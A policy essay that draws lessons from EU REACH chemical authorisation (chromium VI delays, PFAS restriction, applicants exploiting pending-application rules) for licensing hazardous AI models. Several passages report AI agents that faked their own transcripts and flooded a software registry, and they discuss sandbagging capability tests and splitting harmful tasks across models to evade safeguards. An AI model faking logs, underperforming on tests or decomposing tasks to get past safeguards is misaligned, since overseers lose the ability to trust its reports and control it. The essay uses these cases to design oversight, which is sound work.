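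### Conditions that somebody can check

The conditions in the table leave evidence that someone other than the licence holder can examine. A condition such as "use the model responsibly" would be useless to an inspector because it leaves no such evidence.

| Condition | What the holder must do | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of users | Verify each organisation and the staff who use the model | Authority, by auditing a sample of accounts |
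| Logging | Record requests, the model's actions and any changes to the safeguards | Independent assessors inside the company |
| Security of the weights | Protect the model's trained parameters against theft to a stated standard | National cybersecurity agency or testers that it appoints |
| Incident reports | Report listed events within a fixed time and keep the evidence | Authority, by comparing reports with logs and with complaints from victims |

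A developer's identity checks have to be able to distinguish between any customers the licence treats differently. Anthropic's checks could not do this in June 2026. Before it gets a licence, a developer should therefore show that it can cut off a single customer or group.

The logs are useful only if the model cannot alter them. LawAI notes that some of the agents in the attack on Hugging Face faked their own transcripts. A separate system should write the logs, and the developer could send the authority a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which is a short code calculated from the data. The code would no longer match if anyone later changed the records, so the authority could detect tampering without storing customers' confidential work. The authority would still need assessors to check that the system recorded everything.

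*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, proposes five levels of security for model weights. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should withstand the most capable state hackers. A licence could name the required level, and the authority could pay professionals to test it by trying to break in.

Incident reports are the hardest to verify because the authority has to find out about events the developer left out. OpenAI told EU regulators about the Hugging Face attack but did not report an earlier incident in which its agents flooded a public software registry with hundreds of packages. Victims and outside researchers should therefore be able to report directly to the authority. LawAI also recommends giving California's emergency agency the power to compel records and testimony, and requiring developers to keep evidence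 of an incident for five years.

An AI developer that runs a model on its own computers can build the licence conditions into the service, for example by refusing access to a customer's unverified staff, whereas a chemical supplier has to trust downstream users to read a safety data sheet. If the developer delivers the model to a customer's computers, it loses this advantage, and the authority would have to inspect the customer as well.

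### What an authority can withdraw at once

A developer can end access to a model on its own computers within hours. Customers that depend on the model may need time to move their work, so the authority should give notice unless there is an immediate danger. It could also order a smaller step first, such as blocking one kind of request or suspending one customer.

A model on a customer's own computers takes longer to withdraw. The authority can order the customer to stop using the model and delete its copies, but has to inspect the customer's systems to be reasonably sure it has complied. Stopping a training run is quick, but the developer still has to keep its saved copies of the partly trained model secure.

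Withdrawing a licence does not undo what a user has already done with the model. An attacker who has obtained working exploits keeps them, and the owners of the affected software must still fix the flaws. The authority also cannot recall published weights, so a developer must meet every safety requirement before releasing an open-weight model.

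## Deadlines, backlog and use while an application is pending

The conditions of a REACH authorisation take effect only when the European Commission grants it. Until then, a company that applied on time may keep using the substance without meeting those conditions, so it can benefit from a slow decision. The Commission has often been slow, and its attempt to replace authorisations for one group of chemicals with a general restriction has also taken years.

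### The right to continue

Chromium trioxide, which is used in plating, had a latest application date of 21 March 2016 and a sunset date of 21 September 2017. A month before the sunset date, ECHA's *Sunset date for chromium VI compounds approaches* (2017) explained that platers and other users could continue if a company further up their supply chain had applied for their use in time, and that they did not need to do anything extra while the application was pending.

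The rule has a sensible purpose, since a company that applied on time should not have to close because officials are late. The time limits for the expert committees and the Commission's draft add up to about 17 months if the applicant uses all its time to comment. A company that applied on the last possible day could therefore expect a draft decision shortly before the sunset date, and would need the right to continue only briefly after it.

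The right to keep using a substance while an application is pending can also return after a court annuls an authorisation. When the Court of Justice annulled most of the Chemservice authorisation for chromium trioxide in April 2023, it kept the decision's effects in place for up to a year so that the Commission could replace it. The Commission had still not done so in May 2025. According to the Commission, the original application has counted as pending again since 20 April 2024, so the companies it covers may go on using the substance. But they are no longer bound by the authorisation's conditions, its monitoring requirements or the duty to notify ECHA. The European Parliament had sued because it considered the authorisation too lenient, but the annulment left the companies with fewer legal duties. In an earlier case of this kind, the authorisation holder voluntarily kept to at least some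 of the conditions.

Two consortia that include most of the companies had already filed for renewal, and their reports became void. The Commission now treats the reports as new applications that arrived late, so they give no right to continue use. If it refuses the original Chemservice application, the companies will have to stop use until it decides on the new ones.

### What the Ombudsman found

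In 2023, the European Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, opened an inquiry into the delays on her own initiative. Her staff met Commission officials twice and inspected the files on 12 applications. She made her recommendation in October 2024, and her successor, Teresa Anjinho, closed the inquiry in June 2025.

The Commission has three months to prepare a draft decision after it receives the committees' opinions. It took 14.5 months on average, according to figures it gave the European Ombudsman in February 2024. It had reached a final decision within 12 months of the opinions in 38 procedures and later in 151, with the slowest taking 54 months. Another 31 procedures had been open for more than 18 months. If the average covers only finished drafts, the typical delay was longer, because applications still waiting for a draft were left out.

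The Commission has been faster in at least one later case. It received the opinions on the two German plating firms on 29 September 2025 and had a draft ready about six and a half months later. That is less than half the average, though still more than twice the legal limit.

### The Commission's explanations

The Commission told O'Reilly that three months was unrealistic, partly because two of its departments draft each decision and have to agree. It had introduced internal measures in 2018 to meet the deadline, but these worked only for uncontroversial applications. O'Reilly replied that an institution cannot use its own internal organisation as an excuse for missing a legal deadline. The Commission's formal response to her recommendation did not address this point.

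The Commission also said it takes a broader view than RAC and SEAC. It checks their opinions for consistency and sometimes has to find out why they treated similar applications differently. O'Reilly pointed to its internal guidelines, under which both departments should in principle follow the committees. As she understood it, the Commission had never used its power to depart from an opinion on the basis of other evidence, so she saw no reason for the departments to disagree for months or years. But the courts annulled two authorisations because the Commission had accepted favourable conclusions without examining the doubts behind them, so it does need some time for its own checks.

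Some applications lacked information, so the Commission had to request it and wait for supplementary opinions. ECHA initially checks only whether a dossier contains every required part, not whether the contents are good enough. O'Reilly answered that serious uncertainty should lead to a refusal, because the applicant has to prove its case. She suggested that RAC and SEAC flag inadequate applications early, which in her view would not require a change in the law.

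Under EU case law, the Commission must consider all relevant information, including facts that the applicant did not supply. The Commission cited this duty as another cause of delay. O'Reilly noted that the courts had stressed the duty in a case where the Commission had overlooked reliable information that others had already submitted. The Commission acknowledged that the duty did not require it to carry out new scientific investigations.

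The Commission had put all pending applications on hold while it waited for the judgments on lead pigments and chromium trioxide. O'Reilly considered litigation an ordinary part of an institution's work. She also thought the courts' stricter reading of the law made decisions more urgent, because some of the waiting companies might not qualify.

Politics also slowed the procedure. The European Parliament passed resolutions against several draft authorisations, and member states sent comments late or disagreed in the REACH Committee. O'Reilly accepted that the Commission was not to blame for disagreements between governments. But the Commission also checks whether enough governments will support a draft before finishing it. In the European Ombudsman's closing decision, Anjinho said this practice might add to the delays and made the procedure less transparent.

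The Commission's best explanation for the delays is that the number of applications exceeded its capacity and ECHA's. Anjinho did not dispute that this may have contributed to the delays, but held that it could not justify them. She considered three months feasible because the committees have already assessed the evidence in detail. She was right about the law, but the Commission cannot meet a legal deadline without enough officials.

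The Commission agreed to publish fuller records of REACH Committee meetings. It did not accept the recommendation to dismiss inadequate applications promptly, and Anjinho maintained the finding of maladministration. The Ombudsman cannot force an EU institution to comply, so the Commission faced no penalty.

### How a queue grows and who gains from it

A backlog builds up quickly when applications outnumber decisions. Suppose that an authority starts with an empty desk, receives 60 applications a year, decides 25 and takes them in order of arrival. After two years:

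backlog = (60 − 25) × 2 = 70 applications

wait for the last applicant = 70 ÷ 25 = 2.8 years

To clear this backlog over the following two years while still receiving 60 new applications a year, the authority would have to decide 95 a year, almost four times as many as before. The Commission raised its output steeply in 2024, but by then it had a large backlog.

If the authority could dismiss 20 of the 60 applications within weeks and with little work, the backlog after two years would be 30 and the last applicant would wait 1.2 years. O'Reilly's recommendation could therefore make a large difference if many applications are weak enough to dismiss early. The Commission doubts that many are, because RAC and SEAC rarely oppose an applicant.

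For an applicant, a wait after the sunset date is worth the yearly profit from the use multiplied by the length of the wait. If the use earns €2 million a year and the wait lasts 14.5 months:

value of waiting = €2 million × 14.5 ÷ 12 ≈ €2.4 million

The company earns this sum even if the Commission is certain to refuse the application eventually. An application that cost €200,000, roughly the average in ECHA's early surveys, would pay for itself 12 times over.

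Part of a delay may fall before the sunset date, when the use is legal anyway. Suppose a company applies on the last day, 18 months before the sunset date. If the committees need 14.5 months and the Commission takes another 14.5, the draft arrives 11 months after the sunset date. By then the company has gained about €1.8 million, and it can continue the use until the final decision.

The health cost to 70 workers at the benchmark exposure would be roughly €190,000 over 14.5 months, by the method that the British authorities used for APPH, the aircraft-parts plater. This is a small fraction of the company's gain, but the harm would be greater at a plant with poor ventilation, where the missing conditions matter most. Delay also hurts companies with good applications, which cannot plan investments while they wait. It hurts companies that have already paid for a safer process too, because they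 must compete with companies that have not.

### How chromium filled the queue

Companies had sought a licence or a renewal for 585 uses, according to *Authorisation and Restrictions*, a presentation by an ECHA official (Doyle, 2025). About 320 of these uses (55%) involved hexavalent chromium compounds.

Joint applications kept the number of applications down at first, because one supplier or consortium could cover many plating shops. The stricter evidence rules that followed the 2023 judgment made this harder. Companies have also moved to individual licences for other reasons. For example, when the joint authorisation for treating tin-plated steel was due to expire, nobody filed for renewal, and companies that had relied on it obtained their own. Narrower applications are easier to assess properly, but an authority receives more of them.

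On 27 September 2023, five months after the judgment, the European Commission asked ECHA to prepare a restriction on chromium trioxide and the acids that form from it. The Commission considered licensing no longer an appropriate way to control the risk, and noted that the situation was unfair to companies waiting for decisions. The restriction would start on the day the substances left the Authorisation List, leaving no gap between the two systems. ECHA had 12 months to prepare the file.

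ECHA found the proposal too narrow because companies could avoid the restriction by switching to other chromium compounds that still needed a licence, and their applications would keep the authorities overloaded. The European Commission's *Amendment complementing the request of 27 September 2023* (2024) therefore added nine more listed compounds and the unlisted barium chromate, and gave ECHA six more months. It left out three lead chromates, for which ECHA had received no new applications.

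ECHA's 2025 proposal sets limits on workers' exposure and on emissions. A plating shop that met them could continue without a licence of its own. According to ChemLinked, every company would have 18 months to improve its protective measures. In *ECHA publishes its proposals for the restriction of chromium VI substances*, the consultancy Sagentia expects the emission limits to be difficult for companies that use large volumes, whichever version the EU adopts.

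According to the EU Chemicals Platform, SEAC agreed its draft opinion in June 2026 and took comments until 17 August, and a final opinion was due to follow at a later meeting. The Commission then has to draft the restriction and get the member states' approval, which it expects in 2027. With an 18-month transition, the limits would apply to companies from mid-2028 at the earliest. That would be almost five years after the Commission's request and almost 11 years after the sunset date.

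Companies still need licences until the restriction starts. In February 2026, for example, the European Commission partly granted one to the Italian firm Egal. But ECHA will give priority to applications for other substances, according to EcoMundo. Companies with a valid licence may be able to keep its conditions for about 18 months or move straight to the new limits. Applicants will generally not get their fees back, because the fees pay for ECHA's work whatever the outcome.

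Giving priority to other substances is a reasonable use of scarce experts, since the restriction will soon replace any chromium licence they recommend. It also lets companies with old pending applications work without licence conditions for longer.

### The dropped revision

When the Commission answered the Ombudsman in January 2025, it was counting on more restrictions and a revision of REACH to reduce the delays. It dropped the revision on 27 April 2026, which leaves restrictions and the smaller changes it can make through the REACH Committee.

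Those smaller changes can amend the annexes, but the three-month deadline and the right to continue are in the articles of the regulation. Only the Parliament and the Council can change the articles, so both provisions remain law. Anjinho had already warned the Commission not to act as though a future reform had relaxed the deadline.

### Restrictions are slow too

The restriction on PFAS shows how long a general rule can take. PFAS, often called forever chemicals, are about 10,000 synthetic substances that break down extremely slowly. Manufacturers use them in products from rainwear to semiconductors. Some PFAS can cause cancer or impair fertility.

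In July 2021 Germany, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway announced that they would propose a restriction on the whole PFAS family, and they submitted the proposal in January 2023. De la Flor Tejero (2026) reports in *ECHA's update on the REACH restriction on PFAS* that the proposal attracted more than 5,600 comments. The five countries published a revised version covering eight more sectors in June 2025. RAC adopted its opinion in March 2026, three years after the consultation opened, although REACH allows it nine months.

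SEAC adopted its final opinion on 19 November 2026. *Universal PFAS Restriction*, a summary by the consultancy Blue Frog Scientific, describes this as the end of almost five and a half years of formal evaluation. That count starts with the announcement in 2021, and the opinion came just under four years after the proposal was submitted. Boursorama's French news report *Polluants éternels* (2026) says legislation should follow in early 2027.

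The size of the proposal explains only part of the delay. The European Court of Auditors' *Der Ansatz der EU im Bereich PFAS ("Ewigkeitschemikalien")* (2026) found that restricting a PFAS in the EU takes five years on average, and that companies often replace a restricted PFAS with another one. The universal proposal is meant to prevent such replacements, but the EU has started no other PFAS restriction since. Some member states have introduced stricter rules rather than wait.

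A slow restriction can also be worse for the public than a slow licensing decision. While the EU prepares a restriction, every company may carry on, including those that could never have obtained a licence. Restrictions, which the Commission prefers, remove the queue of applicants but do not guarantee earlier protection. Restrictions also need inspectors, and according to the auditors, a third of member states carried out no targeted checks on PFAS under chemicals law between 2020 and 2025.

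### How many applications an AI authority would receive

An AI authority's workload would depend on how many developers there are, how often they release models, and whether each user has to apply. The estimates below assume 15 developers with models above the capability threshold. Six American companies signed the joint safety commitment of September 2026, so a total of 15 allows for Chinese and European developers and for newcomers.

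| Type of application | Assumption | Applications a year |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Two large training runs a year per developer | 30 |
| Release | Four new models a year per developer | 60 |
| Renewal of a release licence | Half the models are still on sale after 12 months | 30 |
| Access, if developers apply for their customers | Four classes of user per developer, two-year licences | 30 |
| Access, if each user applies | 2,000 organisations, two-year licences | 1,000 |

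The authority would receive 150 applications a year if developers applied on behalf of their customers, and 1,120 if each customer applied. The assumptions about training and release could be wrong by a factor of two without changing the result much, but requiring each customer to apply for access could overwhelm the authority. The 60 release applications alone would produce the backlog in the earlier example if the authority could decide only 25 a year.

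Staffing also limits how many applications the authority can examine. If each examination took half a person-year, 150 applications would require 75 examiners. If each took two person-years, as Apollo Research's pilot at OpenAI did, the authority would need 300. Few people outside the developers have the necessary skills, so the authority should probably start with one or two capabilities and add others only as it trains more staff.

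Deadlines also affect the workload. REACH sets a single latest application date for each entry, so the users of a substance tend to apply together. If they receive licences of similar length, they later seek renewal together. An AI law that gave every existing model the same three months to apply would cause a similar surge. The authority could instead set several dates, with the earliest for the models that scored highest in its capability test.

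### Three rules for pending applications

The law could require a developer to stop while its application is pending, allow it to continue, or allow it to continue under interim conditions.

| Rule | Effect of delay on the applicant | Main weakness | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Loses sales | The authority can block a model by not deciding | New releases, especially of open-weight models |
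| Continue | Keeps its profit | No new conditions apply, however long the wait | Minor updates to a licensed model |
| Continue under interim conditions | Keeps part of its profit | A temporary permission may become permanent | Models already in use, and renewals |

Barring use while an application is pending is the natural rule for a new model, because nobody depends on it yet. The rule also gives the developer a reason to submit a complete dossier and answer questions quickly. But defenders have to wait for a useful tool, and officials who dislike a company can delay its application without having to justify a refusal.

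The law therefore has to determine what happens when the authority misses its deadline. Under the EU's Services Directive of 2006, a business normally receives its permit automatically if the authority does not answer in time. Automatic approval would be dangerous for hazardous AI capabilities, because an overloaded authority would license models it had not examined. Automatic refusal would be unfair to developers, who would not learn why they were refused. It would be better to let the developer ask a court to order a decision within two weeks, and to refund the developer's fee. A limited preview for approved partners, such as OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 in June 2026, could also make waiting less harmful.

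REACH lets applicants continue use while their applications are pending, which would work badly for AI. A 14.5-month wait would outlast the 12-month licence that seems suitable for a public release. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.2, five months later. A developer that expected a refusal could sell a model throughout its commercial life and replace it before the decision arrived.

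Under interim conditions, the developer could keep serving its existing customers but could not add new classes of user, weaken the safeguards or publish the model's weights. It would also have to verify users' identities and keep logs. The law itself should set these conditions, so that they apply from the day of the application, before anyone has examined the model. In the chromium case, the companies' duties lapsed when their application became pending again, and standard conditions would have prevented this.

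Interim conditions reduce the profit from delay but do not eliminate it. If they cut the chemical company's profit by 30%, it would still gain €1.7 million from a 14.5-month wait. Limiting the interim period to six months would reduce the gain to €0.7 million, so the time limit reduces it by more than the conditions do. After six months, the authority could extend the period if it had caused the delay, but a developer that had failed to supply information would have to stop.

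### Models already released

When a new law takes effect, some models above the threshold will already be in use. Shutting them all down at once would harm hospitals, banks and others that use them for defence, as customers discovered when Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Exempting them would also be unwise, because they would keep their hazardous capabilities and developers would rush to release new models before the law took effect.

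A developer that runs a model on its own computers could keep running it under interim conditions if it applied by the deadline the authority set for it. If it missed the deadline, it would have to close the model to everyone except customers that needed a short period to move essential work. The authority should examine the most dangerous models first, even if their developers applied last. Examining applications in the order they arrived could leave a highly capable model under interim conditions while officials examined weaker ones, although that method is simple and looks fair.

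For open-weight models, the authority could order the developer to stop distributing new copies while it considered the application. It could also require companies that sell access to the model on their own servers to apply for authorisation. Neither step would affect private copies, so a long examination of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded would achieve little. The authority's staff would do better to spend their time on models they can still control.

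### When a general rule is better

Individual licences are worth the work when applicants differ in ways that affect the decision. Chromium plating became a poor candidate because hundreds of companies had to show much the same thing, nearly all received favourable opinions, and many of the conditions concerned the same ventilation, respirators and measurements. The EU could have set exposure limits once for everyone, which would also have covered companies whose applications were pending.

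A general rule puts less pressure on companies to find substitutes than individual licences do, because a company that meets the limits does not have to analyse alternatives or explain every few years why it still needs the substance. The rule also puts the burden of proof back on the authority. Individual licences are therefore safer for a hazard that few people understand, provided that the authority can process the applications and does not let applicants continue freely while they wait for a decision.

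Releases of the most capable AI models are better suited to individual licences. There would be perhaps 60 a year, each model would have different abilities and safeguards, and one mistake could affect millions of people. Access for routine security work is better suited to a general rule, because a thousand firms that test software with their clients' permission would submit nearly identical applications, and the authority would learn little from reviewing the last 900.

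A general rule could allow any verified security firm to use a licensed model on software whose owner had consented, provided that the firm kept logs and reported incidents. A firm that wanted to do anything else would still need its own licence. The rule could save examiners a lot of work. If each access application took a tenth of a person-year, 1,000 applications a year would occupy 100 examiners. Writing the rule might take 20 person-years once, and inspecting a sample of the firms might take 30 examiners a year.

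The authority would have to adopt such a rule much faster than the EU adopts restrictions. It could do so by covering one use at a time, since the PFAS proposal took so long in large part because it was so broad. The legislature could also let the authority issue a rule for 12 months and amend it when models change. The authority should keep the licence requirement in place until the day the general rule takes effect, as the Commission plans to do with chromium.

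## How applicants exploit the procedure

A company can gain from applying for a REACH licence it is unlikely to get, because it is allowed to keep using the substance until the European Commission decides. Companies can also obtain a licence broader than their evidence supports, or arrange their business so that they don't need one. Most of these practices are legal, and outsiders can rarely tell whether a company adopted them on purpose. After her staff inspected 12 files, the European Ombudsman wrote only that it "cannot be ruled out" that some applicants exploit the right to continued use by submitting too little information.

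### One application for 1,590 sites

A supplier may apply on behalf of its customers, which saves hundreds of small firms from preparing nearly the same dossier. But the supplier may know little about its customers' workplaces. A reviewer can detect this lack of knowledge by comparing the number of sites the application covers with the number that supplied measurements.

The chromium trioxide consortium is a well-documented case. The German company Lanxess applied in 2015 for authorisation of six uses of the substance, and Chemservice later took over as leader of the consortium. According to the Court of Justice's 2023 judgment, reproduced in the Danish law reports MRF (2023), the applicants estimated that 1,590 sites in the EU did functional chrome plating, but they had measurements of workers' exposure from only 23 companies. For surface treatment, they estimated 374 sites in aerospace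 and 515 in other industries, and had measurements from 11 companies.

The plating sites differed in their ventilation, the size of the parts they plated and how much of the work they had automated. RAC found no clear link between such conditions and the measured exposure. The applicants put exposure at 2 µg/m³ for plating and surface treatment, but some measurements were higher. RAC would not endorse the figure as safe.

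A small sample can be good evidence if somebody chooses it at random, but 23 sites would have been too few even then. Suppose that all 23 had good ventilation. At 95% confidence, the share of all sites with poor ventilation could still have been as high as

share = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 0.12, or 12%

That is about 190 of the 1,590 sites.

The Commission argued that nobody could expect the applicants to supply measurements from more than 1,500 sites. The court agreed that requiring data from every site would defeat the purpose of joint applications, but it still required representative data, because otherwise companies could lower the standard of proof by widening their applications. The court also held that the Commission could not fill the gap by ordering measurements after granting the licence, and should have refused the application. The judgment establishes that evidence was missing, but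 not that the consortium withheld any.

Companies still make large joint applications. ECHA's committees have adopted final opinions on one from a successor consortium, according to APA Engineering. Other applications are narrower. Chemservice and four other companies applied separately to cover only the stripping of inorganic finishes in aerospace (European Commission decision, 2025).

As another safeguard, a British joint licence for chrome plating that Casale signed in January 2025 names each workshop and gives it a unique number, so an inspector can easily check who has permission. An authority could combine such a list with measurements at randomly chosen sites.

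An AI developer could likewise apply for one licence to cover thousands of customers and submit evidence from a few well-run banks. No such licence exists yet, so this is a prediction. To be 95% confident that no more than 1% of a large group of customers were breaking the licence conditions, the authority would have to check about 300 of them at random and find no breach.

### Descriptions that exclude nothing

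An applicant that describes a use broadly can get permission for products it has not analysed. The chromium consortium told SEAC that its application did not cover products for which a substitute already worked. But it did not identify those products, so each customer could decide whether its products were covered.

The Commission tried to narrow the licence to cases where the customer needed at least one "key functionality" of chromium trioxide. It listed 16 of these for surface treatment outside aerospace, ranging from corrosion resistance to how fast the coating forms. According to the judgment in MRF, a term such as "hardness" has no practical meaning unless the licence specifies how hard the coating must be. The lists also seemed to cover everything the substance does in those uses, so they excluded nothing. Inspectors would also have had trouble enforcing them.

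The European Commission no longer accepts a group of products defined only by key functionalities or by one typical example, but other licences it had granted on that basis remained valid because nobody had challenged them within two months. The British licence of January 2025 covers "various components with technical performance requirements", which is close to the wording the Commission tells applicants to avoid.

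An AI licence for "organisations that need advanced cyber capabilities" would be just as circular. The authority should instead require a list of tasks, such as testing web servers the user owns, and a list of actions the model may not take.

### Dossiers that are complete only in form

ECHA first checks only whether "all the boxes have been ticked", as the Commission put it, so a company can submit a thin dossier just before the deadline, secure the right to continue using the substance, and supply the details when the committees ask for them. A reviewer would see general statements in the file where there should be measurements, followed by repeated requests for information.

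The evidence that companies do this deliberately is indirect. *Call for action on unreasonable delays and lack of transparency* (2018), by the campaign group ClientEarth, found that companies had applied before the deadline in more than 90% of cases. That proves little, since any company that wanted to avoid an interruption would apply before the deadline too.

Two applications to use the plasticiser DEHP show more clearly how a company can benefit from delay, although the Commission caused the delay in both cases. RAC concluded in 2014 and 2015 that Grupa Azoty and Deza had not shown that they adequately controlled the risk. Because both had applied on time, the use of DEHP could continue while they waited for a decision, and more than three years later the Commission had still not decided either case.

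ClientEarth also found that the two fastest decisions, at five months each, went to Gruppo Colle and Yara France. Both had applied late and could not use the substance while they waited. The two slowest decisions took 28 and 30 months. ClientEarth suspects that the Commission hurries when a delay would hurt a business. Two cases are too few to prove this, and both applications may have been easy to decide.

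Checking a dossier's contents early in the procedure would remove most of the benefit of submitting a thin one. The Ombudsman notes that Article 64(3) already requires RAC and SEAC to verify that an application includes all the information relevant to their work. She accepts that it may be hard to distinguish a dossier with too little information from a full one that leaves doubts. An authority could make this easier by publishing a short list of essential evidence, such as measurements from a representative set of sites, and dismissing any application that still lacked it after 30 days.

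The problem would probably be worse with AI, because a developer can have a language model write several pages under every heading. The authority should therefore ask for the test records themselves and rerun a few of the tests before it accepts the application.

### Alternatives that have to match in every respect

An applicant can rule out every alternative by listing all the properties of the old substance as requirements. The required values in the dossier may match the old product's data sheet, with no evidence that customers need them. In the lead pigments case, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected an extreme version of this approach, a rule that an alternative must involve no loss of performance. The Commission had set that rule, so the ruling does not show that the applicant was abusing the procedure.

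Makers of alternatives are well placed to notice such requirements. When the German company Gerhardi applied to use chromium trioxide for plating plastic car parts, makers of safer methods argued that these would be ready sooner than Gerhardi had stated. The REACH Committee then backed a seven-year licence instead of the proposed 12 years. Chemycal's *The EU Commission grants authorisations for cancer-causing chemical* takes this account from the campaign group ChemSec, which opposed the licence. The makers also wanted to sell their own products, so the case is evidence of a disagreement over timing, not of bad faith by Gerhardi.

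A company seeking access to a hazardous AI model could similarly insist that any substitute match the model's score on every benchmark. The authority should ask which tasks the company needs to do and how well, then invite developers of safer models to show that theirs can do them to that standard.

### Withdrawal before refusal

A company that expects a refusal can withdraw its application. If the sunset date has passed, the company then has to stop using the substance, but it can keep using it until it withdraws. Withdrawing also avoids a published refusal that a court or a later reviewer could cite.

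The clearest sign of exploitation is a withdrawal soon after the authority proposes a refusal. This happened in two of the seven cases the Commission listed for the Ombudsman. Even in those two, the companies may have withdrawn because they had found a substitute or lost interest in the product. Earlier withdrawals are even weaker evidence.

Unless the rules prevent it, a developer could withdraw its application, rename the model and apply again in the hope of a more favourable reviewer. Under EU medicines law, a company that withdraws an application for a new medicine must give the European Medicines Agency its reasons, and the agency publishes whatever assessment it has made, without the trade secrets. An AI authority could guard against such repeat applications by adopting the same rule and relying on the old assessment if the developer applied again.

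### Moving production abroad

REACH controls the use of a listed substance only inside the EU, so a manufacturer can use the substance elsewhere and import the finished article without an authorisation. One company moved its work on a cancer treatment out of the EU because it found the application process too uncertain, but this single case does not show how often companies relocate or whether others do so for the same reason.

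Applicants more often mention relocation as a prediction of what they would do after a refusal. The prediction raises the estimated cost of refusing, and the authority cannot test it without refusing. A serious plan should have produced documents, such as quotations from foreign contractors or a board paper comparing sites. If the dossier contains only a sentence about moving to Turkey, the authority should give the claim little weight.

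After the sunset date, ECHA must consider whether the substance's use in articles poses a risk that is not adequately controlled. If it does, ECHA must propose a restriction, which can cover imports, as the 2020 restriction on four phthalates does. Such a restriction works when the hazardous substance remains in the product, but the coating on a chrome-plated part is normally metallic chromium, which is harmless to the buyer. The cancer risk falls on workers in the foreign plating shop, so a rule about dangerous articles would not prevent plating from moving abroad.

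### The industry's account

Companies may have done much of this in good faith. When Lanxess applied, the courts had not yet set a standard on alternatives, so it could hardly have exploited one. The first court ruling on alternatives came four years later, and the ruling on Lanxess's own application came eight years later. The Commission accepted Lanxess's approach and defended it in court.

Many platers also depend on chromium trioxide for technical reasons. SEAC had doubts about some products but agreed with the consortium that there seemed to be no suitable alternative overall.

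The applicants filed jointly to save money. At roughly €200,000 per use, separate applications from all 1,590 plating sites would have cost about €318 million. The Commission told the court that stricter checks would harm small firms, exceed ECHA's capacity and could require thousands or even millions of separate assessments of alternatives. The court replied that a shortage of staff cannot justify a less thorough examination. According to Sagentia, the annulment left hundreds of customers facing uncertainty.

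This account convincingly explains why the companies applied together, but it is less convincing about the missing measurements. REACH has called for representative exposure data from the start, and a consortium of that size could have paid for measurements at more than 23 companies.

### How AI developers could avoid a licence

No AI law yet works like REACH authorisation, so the evidence on avoidance comes from export controls, public rankings and misuse by customers.

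Companies can avoid a restriction by keeping a product just under its threshold. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both computing power and the speed of data transfer to other chips. Nvidia then legally and openly offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with the transfer speed cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second. A year later the government dropped the limit on transfer speed and tightened the rest of the rule. AI developers will probably design models to fit a licensing threshold in the same way, so the authority needs the power to examine models slightly below it.

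**Splitting a system into parts.** A developer could sell one model that finds software flaws and another that writes exploits, each below the threshold, and let customers connect them. No developer is known to have done this to avoid regulation, but users have shown that the method works. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2024), Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt gave the difficult but harmless parts of a task to a strong model and the harmful parts to a weak one without safeguards. The combination succeeded more often than either model alone. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that attackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had divided an espionage campaign into small, innocent-looking tasks for Claude. The authority should test products together if customers are likely to use them together.

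Applicants can tune a model to the required test. In April 2025 Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had tuned for conversation in LMArena, a ranking based on users' votes. The version that the public could download was different. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4.

A developer trying to avoid a licence would want a low score, not a high one as Meta did. It could train a model to fail the kind of task used in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. A model that behaves differently because it recognises a test is a separate problem.

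A developer could also repeat the test until it got a favourable result. Suppose that the threshold is working exploits for five of 50 programs, and a model succeeds on each program with a probability of 10%. It would score four or fewer 43% of the time. If the developer could run the test three times on fresh programs and submit the lowest score:

chance of at least one score below the threshold = 1 − (1 − 0.43)³ ≈ 0.81, or 81%

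The authority should therefore run the test itself and count every attempt. It should also record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, so it can check that the developer is selling the tested version.

If a law covered only release, a developer could avoid it by keeping its most capable model for internal use and selling the results, such as reports of software flaws. No developer has done this yet, because there has been no licensing law to avoid. But the attack on Hugging Face came from a test inside OpenAI, which shows that a model can cause harm before release. REACH covers a company's own use of a substance as well as its sale, and an AI law should also cover internal use of models.

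A chemical company has to move a factory to escape the rule, but an AI developer could serve the same customers from a foreign data centre. In September 2025 Anthropic said that customers controlled from countries where it does not offer its models, including China, were already getting round that restriction through subsidiaries elsewhere. It then barred companies more than 50% owned from such countries.

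The EU's AI Act covers foreign developers that sell in the EU, and in some cases foreign systems whose output people use there. A licensing law could adopt both rules. The second would cover a foreign security firm that uses an unlicensed model abroad to find exploits and sells them to a European client, although inspectors would have trouble discovering how the firm had found them.

### A checklist for reviewing an AI application

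None of the warning signs below proves that a developer is acting in bad faith. The reviewer should ask for the missing evidence and set a deadline, then refuse the application if the developer cannot supply it.

| What to check | Warning sign | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Customers covered | Evidence from a few customers that the developer chose | A full list, and access to a random sample |
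| Description of use | Wording such as "where necessary" or "advanced users" | Named tasks and forbidden actions |
| Evidence | Long explanations with few results | Original test records, and a rerun of some tests |
| Safer models | Requirements that match the applicant's own model | A comparison for each task, with comments from rival developers |
| Threshold | A score or training run just below the limit | Results of every attempt, and a new test by the authority |
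| Related products | Two products that customers can easily combine | A test of the combination |
| Version | Differences between the model tested and the model on sale | Fingerprints of both sets of weights |
| Internal models | A more capable model that only staff can use | Its test results and the controls on its use |
| Location | Local customers served through a foreign company | Ownership and access records |
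| Effect of refusal | A threat to move abroad with no costs or dates | Quotations, board papers and a timetable |
| Earlier applications | A withdrawal here or in another country | The earlier assessment and the reasons for withdrawing |

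## Where AI differs from chemicals

An AI authority that stopped all of these evasions would still face problems that ECHA rarely has. Anyone can copy a published model and run it from another country, and the people defending a computer system may need the same ability as its attackers. An authority can deal with some of these problems by deciding earlier or faster, but others limit what a single country's licence can achieve.

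### Copies that nobody can recall

A plating company uses up its chromium trioxide, so it has to stop using the chemical soon after its supplier can no longer sell it. Someone who has downloaded an open-weight model needs nothing more from the developer, so they can keep using their copy after the licence is withdrawn. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests models for hacking ability, and its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

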